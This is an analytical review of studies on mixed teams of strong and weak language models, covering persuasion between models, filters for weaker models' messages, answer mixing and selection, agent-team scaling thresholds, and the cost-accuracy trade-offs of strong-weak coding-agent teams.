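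Balanced training made the model both more likely to accept corrections and less likely to give up correct answers, while Hussain and Nielbo's quick instructions never achieved both at once. The untrained model was 1.4 times as likely to accept a correction as to give up a correct answer, and the trained model was 3.5 times as likely. In the invented example, that ratio would have to reach five for the strong model to break even, so listening to the weak partner would still lose it about 1.5 questions after training, down from about 8.

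### The trained model in a team

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B, with and without their training, alongside an untrained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 trivia questions. In their "Are you sure?" test, the 70B model scored 73.1% and the 8B model 61.6% before their answers were questioned. The untrained pair averaged 71.7% and scored 8.7 points lower when the 70B model went first. With the trained 70B model, the average rose to 74.2% and the drop shrank to 2.1 points. If the drops compare the two orders and the averages weight them equally, the untrained pair scored about 76% with the 8B model first and 67% with the 70B model first, while the pair with the trained 70B model scored about 75% and 73%.

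Training therefore removed most of a serious loss in the worse order. It is less clear that training made the weak partner worth including, because the trained pair's average is only 1.1 points above the 70B model alone, and the standard error of a score on 1,000 questions is about 1.4 points.

The order effect seems to contradict the debates of Xu, Hooi and Qiao, in which a strong model did better by speaking first. This is probably because "first" means something different here. Both models give an independent answer before the discussion, so the one that goes first is the first to respond to a disagreement. The discussion ends as soon as the two agree, so if the strong model switches to the weak model's answer in its first reply, the weak model never has to reconsider.

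The researchers also tested the pair on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA. The training had used only trivia, so this was a new kind of task:

| 70B model | Goes first | 70B before discussion | 70B after | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8B | 74.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Untrained | 70B | 73.2% | 74.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained | 8B | 73.2% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| Trained | 70B | 74.5% | 78.6% | 78.3% |

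Here the weaker model did not lower the stronger one's score, even without training. The 70B model gained 1 point from the discussion when it went first and almost 4 when it went second. Training raised its score when going first to the level it reached when going second. Some of these gains may come just from having another attempt.

To find out what the training had taught, the researchers predicted with 96% accuracy when a trained 8B model would change its answer. Only two of the six factors they tried were significant: the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. The confidence expressed by either side was not significant. Relying on these probabilities is close to how an ideal reader would treat a message, but it works only as well as the model's sense of what is plausible.

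The weak partner in these teams, Llama-3.1-8B, was also one of the two models whose conversations supplied the training data. The 70B model may have learned to handle this partner's arguments, so an unfamiliar partner would be a harder test. That test is worth running because persuasion depended on the particular pair of models in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and Popa, 2026), which covered seven open-weight models. Neither a model's size nor the consistency of its answers when alone reliably predicted which model would persuade the other, and in some pairs a small model overturned the judgments of a much larger one.

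## Does filtering out a weaker model's messages recover the loss?

Training a strong model to resist bad arguments requires access to its parameters, which users of commercial models usually don't have. A filter doesn't require that access because it withholds some messages before the model reads them, but deciding which ones to withhold is difficult.

### Pruning a debate

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, proposed an early filter for debates. They wanted to counter what they call the "tyranny of the majority", in which an answer that many models repeat drowns out the others and even the question itself. In their mathematical account, a model weighs each possible idea about a question by multiplying everything it has read:

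weight of an idea = prior × P(question | idea) × P(response 1 | idea) × P(response 2 | idea) × …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that given only the question, the right idea is four times as likely as a wrong one, and that each mistaken response is twice as likely under the wrong idea as under the right one. One such response cuts the odds to two to one, a second makes them even, and a third makes the wrong idea twice as likely as the right one. The formula counts every response as independent evidence, even if three weak models made the same mistake for the same reason.

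Their remedy has three steps, which they apply before each new round:

1. Quality pruning keeps the half of all responses so far that are closest in meaning to the question.
2. Diversity pruning picks from these the responses that differ most from each other, up to the number of debaters.
3. Misconception refutation has a model list the errors in each remaining response and correct them with as few changes as possible.

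Estornell and Liu measure closeness with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but closeness is a poor guide to correctness. In one of their examples, several models confuse West Virginia, the subject of a well-known song, with Virginia, and an answer about the wrong state is just as close to the topic as one about the right state. With six debaters, the diversity step also has nothing to discard until the third round, because the pool contains 6, 12 and then 18 responses, and half of these is 3, 6 and 9.

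The tests included mixed teams, with three copies of one model and three of another. The models were GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and, in uniform teams only, Llama-2-7B, all of them old by late 2026. Across three mixed teams and four benchmarks, ordinary debate scored below the stronger model alone in five of 12 cases:

| Team | Benchmark | Stronger model alone | Ordinary debate | Debate with all three steps |
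|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Mistral | MMLU | 73% | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 and Mistral | TruthfulQA | 61% | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 | TruthfulQA | 61% | 56% | 62% |
| Llama-3 and Mistral | TruthfulQA | 53% | 49% | 53% |
| Llama-3 and Mistral | Arithmetic | 25% | 22% | 23% |

In these five cases, the three steps reduced the average shortfall from 5.0 points to 1.4. The individual TruthfulQA gains are uncertain because each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, but all three TruthfulQA scores rose.

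The steps raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points in mixed teams and 3.8 points in teams made up of a single model, so there is no sign that they work specifically against weak partners. Six copies of GPT-3.5 using the same steps scored 79% on MMLU and 69% on TruthfulQA, so anyone who knew GPT-3.5 was the stronger model would have done better to leave Mistral out.

Most of the gain also seems to come from correcting messages rather than removing them. Estornell and Liu tested each step separately, though only in uniform teams. These are the averages over four teams and four benchmarks:

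| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 58.9% |
| Quality pruning only | 57.3% |
| Diversity pruning only | 56.2% |
| Misconception refutation only | 60.9% |
| All three | 62.5% |

Each kind of pruning lowered accuracy when used alone. Refutation accounted for more than half of the combined gain, but it requires extra calls to a model that checks and rewrites every response. A fair comparison would give ordinary debate the same number of extra calls. Estornell and Liu expected pruning and refutation to work best together, because refutation then corrects responses that are already relevant and varied.

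Filtering out a weaker model's messages also doesn't remove its vote. In Wynn and colleagues' team of one GPT and two Mistrals, most of the loss came from pooling the votes, so a filter that undid all the harm from the discussion would still have recovered less than a third of the loss.

### Removing drafts that are known to be wrong

Gong and colleagues tested removal in a pipeline, where there is no vote. They used the answer key to find the wrong drafts, so the results show what a filter with perfect knowledge could achieve. GPT-4o-mini was both the upstream and the downstream model, so this was not a strong–weak pair. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points:

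| Benchmark | Wrong drafts | Removing a wrong draft | Removing a right draft | Removing every draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 92 of 150 | +10.9 | −20.7 | −1.3 |
| MuSiQue | 70 of 160 | +6.7 | −18.9 | −7.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 16 of 120 | +1.7 | −25.4 | −21.8 |

Gong and colleagues give the cost of removing right drafts as 20.7 to 25.4 points. The cost for each benchmark follows from the other columns. On BIRD, for example,

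(92 × 10.9 − 58 × *c*)/150 = −1.3

gives a cost *c* of 20.7. The same calculation gives 25.4 for 2WikiMultihopQA, which confirms that these two figures are the ends of the published range. For MuSiQue it gives 18.9, slightly outside that range.

Removing only the wrong drafts would raise overall accuracy by 6.7 points on BIRD, 2.9 on MuSiQue and 0.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The gains are modest because GPT-4o-mini couldn't answer most of these questions without a draft either.

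### How accurate does a detector have to be?

A real filter has to guess which drafts are wrong. Suppose that removing a wrong draft gains *g* points, removing a right one costs *c*, and a share *p* of the drafts that the detector removes really are wrong. The average effect of a removal is

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

and this is positive only if

*p* > *c*/(*g* + *c*)

The break-even point is 20.7/(10.9 + 20.7), or about 66%, on BIRD and 74% on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it is 25.4/(1.7 + 25.4), or about 94%, so one mistaken removal cancels out the benefit of about 15 correct ones. The rule assumes that the right and wrong drafts a detector picks are typical of right and wrong drafts in general.

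The required precision is highest on the datasets where it is hardest to reach. Suppose a hypothetical detector flags 60% of wrong drafts and 5% of right ones. On BIRD, about 55 of the 58 drafts it flagged would be wrong, a precision of 95%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where few drafts are wrong, it would flag about 10 wrong drafts and 5 right ones, a precision of 65%.

Gong and colleagues tried a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw the draft and the evidence. GPT-4o-mini then answered the flagged questions without the draft:

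| Benchmark | Precision needed | Detector's precision | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 66% | 91.8% | 40.0% | 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 74% | 81.1% | 53.9% | 55.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 94% | 35.0% | 74.2% | 73.0% |

Accuracy rose where the detector was precise enough and fell where it wasn't, as the rule predicts. The changes are small compared with the 95% confidence intervals, which extend about 7 or 8 points either side of each score. Some of the gain may also come from the second attempt. Rerunning GPT-4o-mini on the flagged questions brought accuracy to 44.7% on BIRD and 55.3% on MuSiQue, nearly the same as removing the draft did.

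The detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also more capable than the model it protects. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller, cheaper model in the same family, scored 57.3% on BIRD when it answered alone, compared with 46.0% for the filtered pipeline. Before using Gemini 2.5 Pro to check every draft, it makes sense to test how well it answers the questions itself.

### Replacing the reader or pointing to the error

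Giving the question to a different model helped more than just removing the draft. On questions with a wrong draft, replacing GPT-4o-mini as the downstream model added another 10.9 points on BIRD, 24.1 on MuSiQue and 22.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Most of this gain reflects the replacement model's ability. Across eight replacement models on BIRD, accuracy when working alone explained 77% of the variation in how much each one recovered.

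Gong and colleagues conclude that a different model can help even if it is no more capable. GPT-4.1-mini scored about the same as GPT-4o-mini on BIRD overall (44.0% against 43.3%), but it recovered 17.4 points on the questions with wrong drafts, compared with 10.9 when GPT-4o-mini answered again without the draft. The choice of questions may explain this difference. GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts, so these were all questions it had already got wrong. Another model with the same overall accuracy would probably do better on them, whether or not it saw a draft. DeepSeek-V3.2 recovered only 9.8 points, so switching to a different model does not always give this advantage.

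A filter could mark the error in a draft instead of removing the draft. When Gong and colleagues named the actual conflict between the draft and the evidence, performance improved significantly on BIRD (*p* = 0.003) and MuSiQue (*p* = 0.016). A warning about an invented conflict didn't help, so the model was responding to the specific information rather than just becoming more careful.

### Passing on evidence without the argument

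Some filters don't judge whether a message is right. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Siboni, Springer and Rostami, 2026) separates the evidence in a message from the sender's opinion about it. In its tasks, every agent gets the same evidence, and a few agents each get one more piece. In the paper's example, a patient's chart suggests a heart attack, but three test results, each known to a different agent, together point to a tear in the main artery.

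In ordinary message passing, agents read each other's full messages, which keep repeating the chart and the wrong diagnosis. Siboni and colleagues put a router between the agents that follows these rules:

1. When a message restates a piece of the sender's evidence, forward the original sentence and nothing else.
2. Forward each sentence only once per round, however many agents repeat it.
3. Don't forward a sentence to an agent that already has it.

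The router recognises a restatement by its rare words, so it needs no training and no calls to a model. After answering alone, the agents exchange messages for six rounds and then vote. These are the results for groups of 16 on HiddenBench, a set of multiple-choice problems in which the shared evidence favours a wrong option:

| What each agent receives | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full messages from six random agents | 6% | 16% |
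| A random sample of restated evidence, same size as the router's selection | 6% | 11% |
| A model's summary of all messages, limited to the same length | 3% | 2% |
| All restated evidence, with repeats | 53% | 48% |
| Each restated sentence once, even if already known, same size | 81% | 56% |
| The router's selection | 86% | 79% |

Shortening the messages by random sampling or summarizing wasn't enough. Across three benchmarks and two main models, the router raised accuracy by an average of 39 to 77 points and used 10% to 46% less text. Newer commercial models also gained. In groups of 16, accuracy rose from 27% to 92% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and from 34% to 95% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

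These gains are far larger than those of any other filter here, partly because the tasks were built to make ordinary discussion fail. The router still scored below groups in which every agent had all the evidence from the start. On a separate set of HiddenBench problems, these groups scored 91% with either main model, and the router reached 88%. On MuSiQue, they scored 81% and 75%, compared with 57% and 55% for the router. Forwarding evidence therefore recovers most of the loss on some tasks but much less on others.

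Much of the loss came from the opinions that senders attached to the evidence. When Siboni and colleagues sent the senders' reasoning and answers along with the selected evidence, accuracy on HiddenBench fell from 88% to 44% for Qwen and from 88% to 54% for Olmo. Adding only the answers made little difference on HiddenBench (84% and 90%) but lowered accuracy on MuSiQue to 42% and 30%. The HiddenBench results fit Hao and colleagues' finding that a wrong answer is more persuasive when it comes with reasons.

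Even the sender's wording of a fact can be harmful. Forwarding the sender's restatement instead of the original sentence lowered accuracy by 35 to 51 points, while a neutral paraphrase of the original lowered it by at most 2 points. In one example, the original sentence was that a community centre had a chemical leak and was safe only for short visits, and an agent restated this as confirmation that it was safe for a full day.

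All of these groups used copies of one model, so the results only suggest what would happen in a team that mixes strong and weak models. The method looks promising when a weak model collects information for a strong one, because the strong model would see the source rather than the weak model's reading of it. But the router can forward only what the sender mentions. With Qwen3-8B, a missing piece of evidence reached about 80% of the agents that needed it. A weaker model might overlook the decisive sentence more often.

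The router also doesn't check whether evidence is true. When Siboni and colleagues gave one agent a false "official update", accuracy with the router fell from 88% to 82% for Qwen and from 88% to 79% for Olmo. The router can't pass on code, plans or calculations either, because they have no original sentence to forward. In Gong and colleagues' pipeline, the downstream model already has all the evidence, so the router would forward nothing, which is the same as removing every draft.

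### Predicting who will benefit

*CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the models' confidence to decide which messages to send. Five agents answer a question, and the system groups them by answer. The most confident agent in each group becomes its leader, and only leaders continue the discussion. The system then estimates how much each leader would benefit from reading each of the others, skips the exchanges with the lowest estimates, and lets the leaders revise their answers. Finally, a model reads all five agents' answers and writes the group's answer.

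An agent's confidence is the average probability it assigned to the words it wrote. For a reader with confidence *c* and a sender with confidence *s* who gave a different answer, the predicted benefit is

4*c*(1 − *c*)*s* − 0.2 × (1 + 2*c*)/(2 + 2*c* + 2*s*) + 0.2(1 − *c*)

The first term is largest for a reader whose confidence is 0.5. The second accounts for models' tendency to stick to their answers, and the third adds a little for unsure readers. If the sender's confidence is 0.8, the benefit is 0.76 for a reader at 0.6 but 0.20 for a reader at 0.9. This formula simplifies another that gives −0.21 for the reader at 0.9, which would mean withholding the message. The ranking of links is therefore more meaningful than whether a score is above zero.

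Before building the system, Ma and colleagues checked whether a simpler score could predict which messages would correct a wrong answer. The score was the sender's confidence if the two agents disagreed and zero if they agreed. It ranked a helpful message above an unhelpful one 74% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing whether the agents disagree is enough to get many of these rankings right, because over 83% of pairs produced no correction and an agent that agrees with the reader is unlikely to correct it. The test also counted harmless and harmful messages together as "unhelpful", but a filter for weak messages has to separate corrections from harmful flips, and both usually happen when agents disagree.

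The measured benefit is mainly speed. These are average accuracies on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with five copies of one model:

| Model | Vote of five separate answers | Ordinary debate | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.7% | 65.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.1% | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.0% | 86.5% | 85.8% |

With Qwen2.5-14B, the filtered debate took half as long as the ordinary one, but so did a simple vote among five separate answers. When Ma and colleagues dropped links at random instead of by prediction, accuracy was only 0.2 points lower, at 85.8%.

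The method could be riskier in a team of strong and weak models, which Ma and colleagues did not test. Confidence scores from different models may not be on the same scale, whereas scores from copies of one model are. A weak model that assigns high probabilities to its mistakes would look like a valuable source of corrections.

### Filtering by model or by message

The simplest filter for a strong–weak pair is to remove everything the weak model writes. It requires knowing only which model is weaker, and when the strong model has all the information and gives the final answer, the result is the solo baseline. Filtering by message could do better by keeping the weak model's useful contributions, but it needs some way to recognise them:

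| Filter | What it needs to know | Tested in strong–weak teams? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all messages from one model | Which model is weaker | Yes, in Gong and colleagues' pipeline |
| Quality and diversity pruning | How similar texts are in meaning | Yes, but only together with refutation |
| Remove wrong drafts | The correct answers, or a good detector | No |
| Forward only missing evidence | The original evidence and who has it | No |
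| Drop links with little predicted benefit | Each model's answer and confidence | No |

Removing all of a weak model's messages is equivalent to using a detector that flags every message, so the detector's precision equals the model's error rate. On BIRD, 61% of GPT-4o-mini's drafts were wrong, slightly below the 66% needed to break even when GPT-4o-mini was also the reader. But the break-even point depends on the reader. Removing the same drafts improved Kimi K2.6's score by 12.0 points and GLM-5's by 12.7, because these stronger models could answer more of the questions without the drafts, so losing the correct ones hurt them less.

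For a strong reader, the better default is therefore to withhold the weak model's drafts and look for the few worth sending. In Gong and colleagues' main experiment, a perfect filter that showed a draft only when it corrected a wrong answer would have raised scores above the solo baselines by 4.3 points for Kimi, 1.9 for GLM-5 and 2.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus. A real filter would capture only part of that gain, and the user would still pay for both the weak model and the filter.

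Removing a weak model entirely makes less sense when it has information that the strong model lacks. In Davidson and colleagues' maze, ignoring the weaker partner would leave the strong model with only half the map. A filter there would have to keep the weak model's observations and discard its conclusions, which is possible only if it can tell the two apart.

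## When does adding a weaker model help?

Adding a weaker model helps if it gets some questions right that the strong model gets wrong and the system can tell which ones, or if it does part of the work well enough for less money. Experiments on mixing in a weaker model's answers have conflicting results, but the evidence on giving it part of the work to save money is clearer.

### Mixing answers from different models

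In Mixture-of-Agents, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, several models answer a request and another model combines their answers into a new one. The method seemed to benefit even from worse answers. Wang and colleagues reported that a mix of openly available models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. On this benchmark, a judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer.

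The mix also produced many more answers per request than GPT-4o did, so the gain could have come from extra attempts. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* tested this by keeping the combining model the same and replacing the six models' answers with six answers from the best of them, WizardLM-2-8x22B. A single WizardLM answer scored 53.1%, the mix of six models 59.1%, and the six combined WizardLM answers 65.7%. Mixing therefore beat the best model alone, but adding five more answers from that model helped more than adding answers from the five weaker ones. Wang and colleagues had earlier got a different result from a similar comparison, possibly because their repeated answers came from a weaker model.

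Mixing did worse on questions with definite answers. The same paper used three small models, each the best of the three on one benchmark: MMLU, CRUX (predicting what short programs do) or MATH (competition problems). It tried 13 mixes, always with six answers and with Qwen2-7B as the combining model:

| Answers combined | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best model alone) | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
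| Best of the 13 mixes | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six from the best model | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

Mixing scored below the solo baseline on CRUX and MATH, even when the best of 13 mixes was chosen separately for each benchmark, which gives mixing an advantage. Some of that loss may come from Qwen2-7B, which wrote the final answers but scored only 36.3% on CRUX and 53.8% on MATH by itself. On MATH, even when Qwen2-7B combined six answers from the specialist, the result was slightly worse than the specialist's own answers.

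*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* explains the results as a trade-off between quality and diversity. Quality is the average solo accuracy of the models that supply the six answers, and diversity is roughly the number of truly different answers among the six. The paper fitted this equation to about 70 combinations per benchmark, with quality and diversity measured in standard deviations:

score = *α* × quality + *β* × diversity + *γ*

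| Benchmark | *α* | *β* | Extra diversity needed to offset one unit of lost quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.56 | 1.84 | 1.4 |
| CRUX | 4.55 | 1.42 | 3.2 |
| MATH | 4.72 | 2.84 | 1.7 |

Diversity and quality both helped, but quality mattered more on every benchmark tested. A weaker model usually adds diversity and lowers quality, so it helps only if its answers are different enough to make up for being worse.

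The effect should therefore depend on how much weaker the added model is, and one small test fits this. After the system had combined 30 answers from Qwen2-7B on MMLU, adding the equally accurate Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy by around 2%, while adding DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which is about 5 points less accurate, lowered it by more than 1.5%.

Mixing models also had a slight advantage when questions from all three benchmarks were combined without labels showing which benchmark each came from. Two of the 13 mixes beat six answers from the best all-round model, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

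### Selecting, voting and combining

A system that collects several answers can blend them, or pick one and discard the rest. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) compared these methods on 42 open-ended tasks, from debugging code to writing fiction. The main team was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three other models judged the team's final answer against a single answer from Opus, so a win rate of 50% means the team did no better than Opus.

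In some conditions, the same judges had also selected the team's answer, which gave those teams an advantage. A second panel that had taken no part in the selection therefore scored the answers again:

| Team | Final answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Judges select one | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Members vote for one | 49.6% | 50.6% |
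| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Claude Sonnet combines all three | 17.9% | 31.2% |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges select one | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Opus, Haiku, Gemini | Judges select one | 92.9% | 72.6% |

Selection did best and combining did worst with both panels. Selection's lead over voting shrank from 31 points to about 11 under the independent judges, so much of the original advantage probably came from using the same judges twice. The independent results come from only two judges, because they exclude a third, GPT-4o-mini, which declared a tie in 99.6% of its comparisons.

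The six models in the AlpacaEval experiment averaged 37% alone, but their combined answer scored 59.1%, higher than the best of them. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that combining failed in their newer experiment because it averages away the best answer, but the AlpacaEval result shows that this can't be true of combining in general. Claude Sonnet, a smaller model than Opus, wrote the combined answer in the newer experiment, so some of the loss may come from using a weaker model to write the final answer. Having Sonnet combine three answers from Opus would help separate the two explanations.

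The last row of the table is the most direct evidence that a weaker model can help. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Haiku, a small model, raised the win rate from 81.0% to 92.9% and cut the cost by 60%. Maryanskyy and colleagues propose that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognise, but they hadn't planned this comparison in advance and label it exploratory.

It also doesn't isolate the effect of Haiku, because GPT-5.4 was removed from the team at the same time. The judges may have preferred Gemini's answers to GPT-5.4's. If so, a team of only Opus and Gemini could have done just as well.

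Opus may also have been the wrong baseline, because Gemini alone might have beaten it on these tasks. When the team was three copies of Opus, the selected answer was about as good as a single Opus answer. If Opus's selected answers were no better than that in the team with Haiku, they would win about half the time, and at least 86% of the selected answers would have to come from Gemini or Haiku for the team to win 92.9% of the time. The experiment is reasonable evidence that selecting works better than voting on open-ended tasks, but weak evidence that adding a weaker model produces better answers than the best member alone.

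### How good does the selector have to be?

An invented example shows how much a system depends on its selector. A strong and a weak model are both right on 52% of questions, only the strong one is right on 28%, only the weak one on 8%, and neither on 12%. Alone, the strong model scores 80% and the weak one 60%. A perfect selector would reach the at-least-one-correct score of 88%.

Selection matters only on the 36% of questions where exactly one model is right. If the selector picks the right answer on a share *s* of these, the pair scores

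52 + 36*s*

which beats the strong model's 80 only if *s* is greater than 28/36, or about 78%. A selector that is right 70% of the time might seem useful, but it would bring the pair down to 77.2%. One that is right 90% of the time would bring it up to 84.4%.

The bar is so high because always choosing the strong model already gives the right answer on 28 of those 36 questions. In general, the selector has to be right on more than

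*a*/(*a* + *b*)

of the split questions, where *a* is the share that only the strong model gets right and *b* the share that only the weak one does. If the weak model were the only one right on just 2% of questions instead of 8%, the bar would rise to 93%. For two equally accurate models it is 50%, so any selector better than a coin toss would help.

Maryanskyy and colleagues give an equivalent formula on a scale where 0 is random selection and 1 is perfect selection:

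threshold = (best member − average member)/(perfect selection − average member)

For the invented pair, this is (80 − 70)/(88 − 70), or about 0.56. Random selection is right on half of the split questions, so a value of 0.56 again means being right on about 78% of them. The formula assumes that copies of the best model gain nothing from selection. That was roughly true of Opus, but six answers from WizardLM did much better than one, so for some models the required value is higher than the formula gives.

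A selector can most easily choose well enough for a weaker model to help when it can check answers, for example by running code against a test. Without such a check, the strong model often has to act as the selector, and it again has to accept corrections without giving up correct answers.

### The accuracy above which extra agents stop paying

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that predicts when a team of agents will do better than a single agent. They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first kind, agents worked independently and a program joined their results. The other three used a coordinator, a debate among equals, or a coordinator plus messages between workers. In the main experiment, every member of a team ran on the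 same model. Extra agents tended to help when a single agent scored below about 45% and to hurt when it scored above that.

The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, shows where this number comes from. The researchers fitted an equation for a system's score, and its relevant part is

0.040 × agents − 0.236 × agents × solo accuracy

Here "agents" is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, and both it and solo accuracy are measured in standard deviations from their averages. The two terms cancel when solo accuracy is 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations above average, which the paper converts to about 45%.

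The threshold is only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the −0.236 is held fixed, that puts the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The −0.236 is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark.

The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). But each case had only 20 tasks, the comparison used the best of the four teams, and all 16 cases were also in the data used for the final equation. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

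The type of task can matter more than solo accuracy. Single agents averaged 34.9% on a financial analysis benchmark and 34.4% on Terminal-Bench, both well below the threshold. Teams with a coordinator averaged 63.1% on the financial tasks but only 27.8% on Terminal-Bench. The financial tasks split naturally into parts that agents can research separately.

A later test found no benefit even below the threshold. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, had agents handle simulated customer service conversations, either alone or as a team of three copies with a coordinator. The teams scored 28 points lower on average. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, they lost 13 and 22 points. The team's design may explain some of the loss, because the coordinator never saw descriptions of the tools it was giving orders about. A limit on how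 much text the team could write also contributed, but without it the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as much text.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about weak partners, but *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* includes a small test of 13 mixed teams on web research. As reported earlier, mixed teams with a coordinator did much worse than teams made up only of the strong model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2.0 points higher than strong-only teams, and the preprint attributes most of that small gain to the stronger member.

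The strong model's role in the team also mattered. For each of the three developers, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator and strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% when every agent was strong. If each score is based on the benchmark's 100 questions, that difference is only about 1.5 standard errors.

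### Cheap helpers for a strong coding agent

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on weak partners. It mixes three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6: Sol, the strongest, then Terra and the much cheaper Luna. Its main benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks. In each, agents receive a finished program and its documentation, but not its code, and have to write a program that behaves the same way.

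One agent led the team and could delegate planning, implementation or verification to workers. Teams in which every agent was Sol did better than Sol alone but cost three to seven times as much. Replacing the workers with Luna had very different effects depending on their job:

- As planners, they raised the score. The team gained 47.5% of what an all-Sol team gained over Sol alone, for 13.9% of the extra cost.
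- As implementers, they pulled the team below Sol alone while still adding to the cost.
- As verifiers, they left the score about the same.

The planners' main job was to run the original program and report how it behaved. Sol could use their observations and still write all the code itself, which is close to the filter that the maze task needed. When a weak model worked as an implementer, its mistakes went straight into the code that Sol had to put together.

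Adding more Luna planners kept raising the score, from 3.2% above Sol alone with two planners to 7.1% with sixteen. The team with sixteen came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less. Adding implementers and verifiers stopped helping beyond four. These team-size results come from a single run of each team, and Sol alone never received the same budget for extra attempts, so they don't show that adding Luna is the best way to spend the money.

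Cheap workers also couldn't replace a strong lead. Terra with Luna workers scored 10.3% below Sol working alone. Strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator in web research, but there the workers do the searching and reading that the answer depends on, whereas in the planning teams the lead writes the program. In both cases, the teams did better when the strong model did the work that mattered most to the result.

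Delegating implementation worked best on Commit0-Lite, a smaller benchmark that supplies each program's layout, so planning isn't always the best job to hand over. Two equally capable agents can also do badly when they share a task as peers. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share work.

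### What the savings look like in dollars

An older study gives the cost of many more ways to divide the work. Gandhi, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Strong-Weak Model Collaboration for Repo-level Code Generation*, tested them on 300 real software issues from SWE-bench Lite. A search tool finds the relevant files, and a model writes a patch, trying again if the patch isn't in a valid format. The table shows the share of issues resolved and the total cost for two pairs of models:

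| Arrangement | o4-mini with GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 15.3%, $4.53 | 20.3%, $7.02 |
| Strong model alone, one attempt | 38.0%, $23.62 | 26.3%, $21.28 |
| Strong model alone, with retries | 45.3%, $33.33 | 33.7%, $46.22 |
| Strong model tries once, weak model handles retries | 41.7%, $25.34 | 33.0%, $27.74 |
| Strong model plans, weak model writes the patch | 29.3%, $29.68 | 25.3%, $28.59 |
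| Weak model tries first, strong model steps in if no patch is valid | 15.3%, $6.06 | 20.7%, $8.96 |
| Weak model trims the code, strong model writes the patch | 27.3%, $56.02 | 16.0%, $54.74 |

In the best arrangement, the strong model made the first attempt and the weak model only refined it until the format was valid. With o3-mini and Qwen, this resolved two fewer issues than o3-mini with retries and cost 40% less. With o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini, it resolved 11 fewer issues and cost 24% less. The weak model still had to be good enough. When the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B handled o3-mini's retries, the pair resolved no more issues than a single attempt by o3-mini.

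The worst value came from having the weak model remove code it considered irrelevant before the strong model saw it. With o3-mini and Qwen, this resolved fewer issues than Qwen alone and cost more than o3-mini alone. The strong model needed more than five attempts per issue on average, and many of its patches never reached a valid format. In ProgramBench, by contrast, the cheap planners helped by giving the strong model more information and leaving it free to look for itself.

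Having the strong model plan while the weak one wrote the patch was also poor value. The plans helped the weak models, but for both pairs, a single attempt by the strong model alone cost less and resolved more issues.

Letting the weak model go first was cheap but barely helped, because the strong model was used only when the weak one failed to produce a valid patch. This test is a poor selector because a valid patch may still not fix the problem. Even with perfect selection, the weak model, GPT-4o-mini, would have solved only 21.7% of issues with about 16 attempts at each, at roughly the cost of o4-mini with retries.

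The 40% saving also depends on choosing o3-mini as the strong model. A single attempt by o4-mini alone resolved 38.0% of the issues for $23.62, which is more issues for less money than the best pairing with o3-mini. Anyone who could use o4-mini would therefore have gained more by switching to it than by adding a weaker model.
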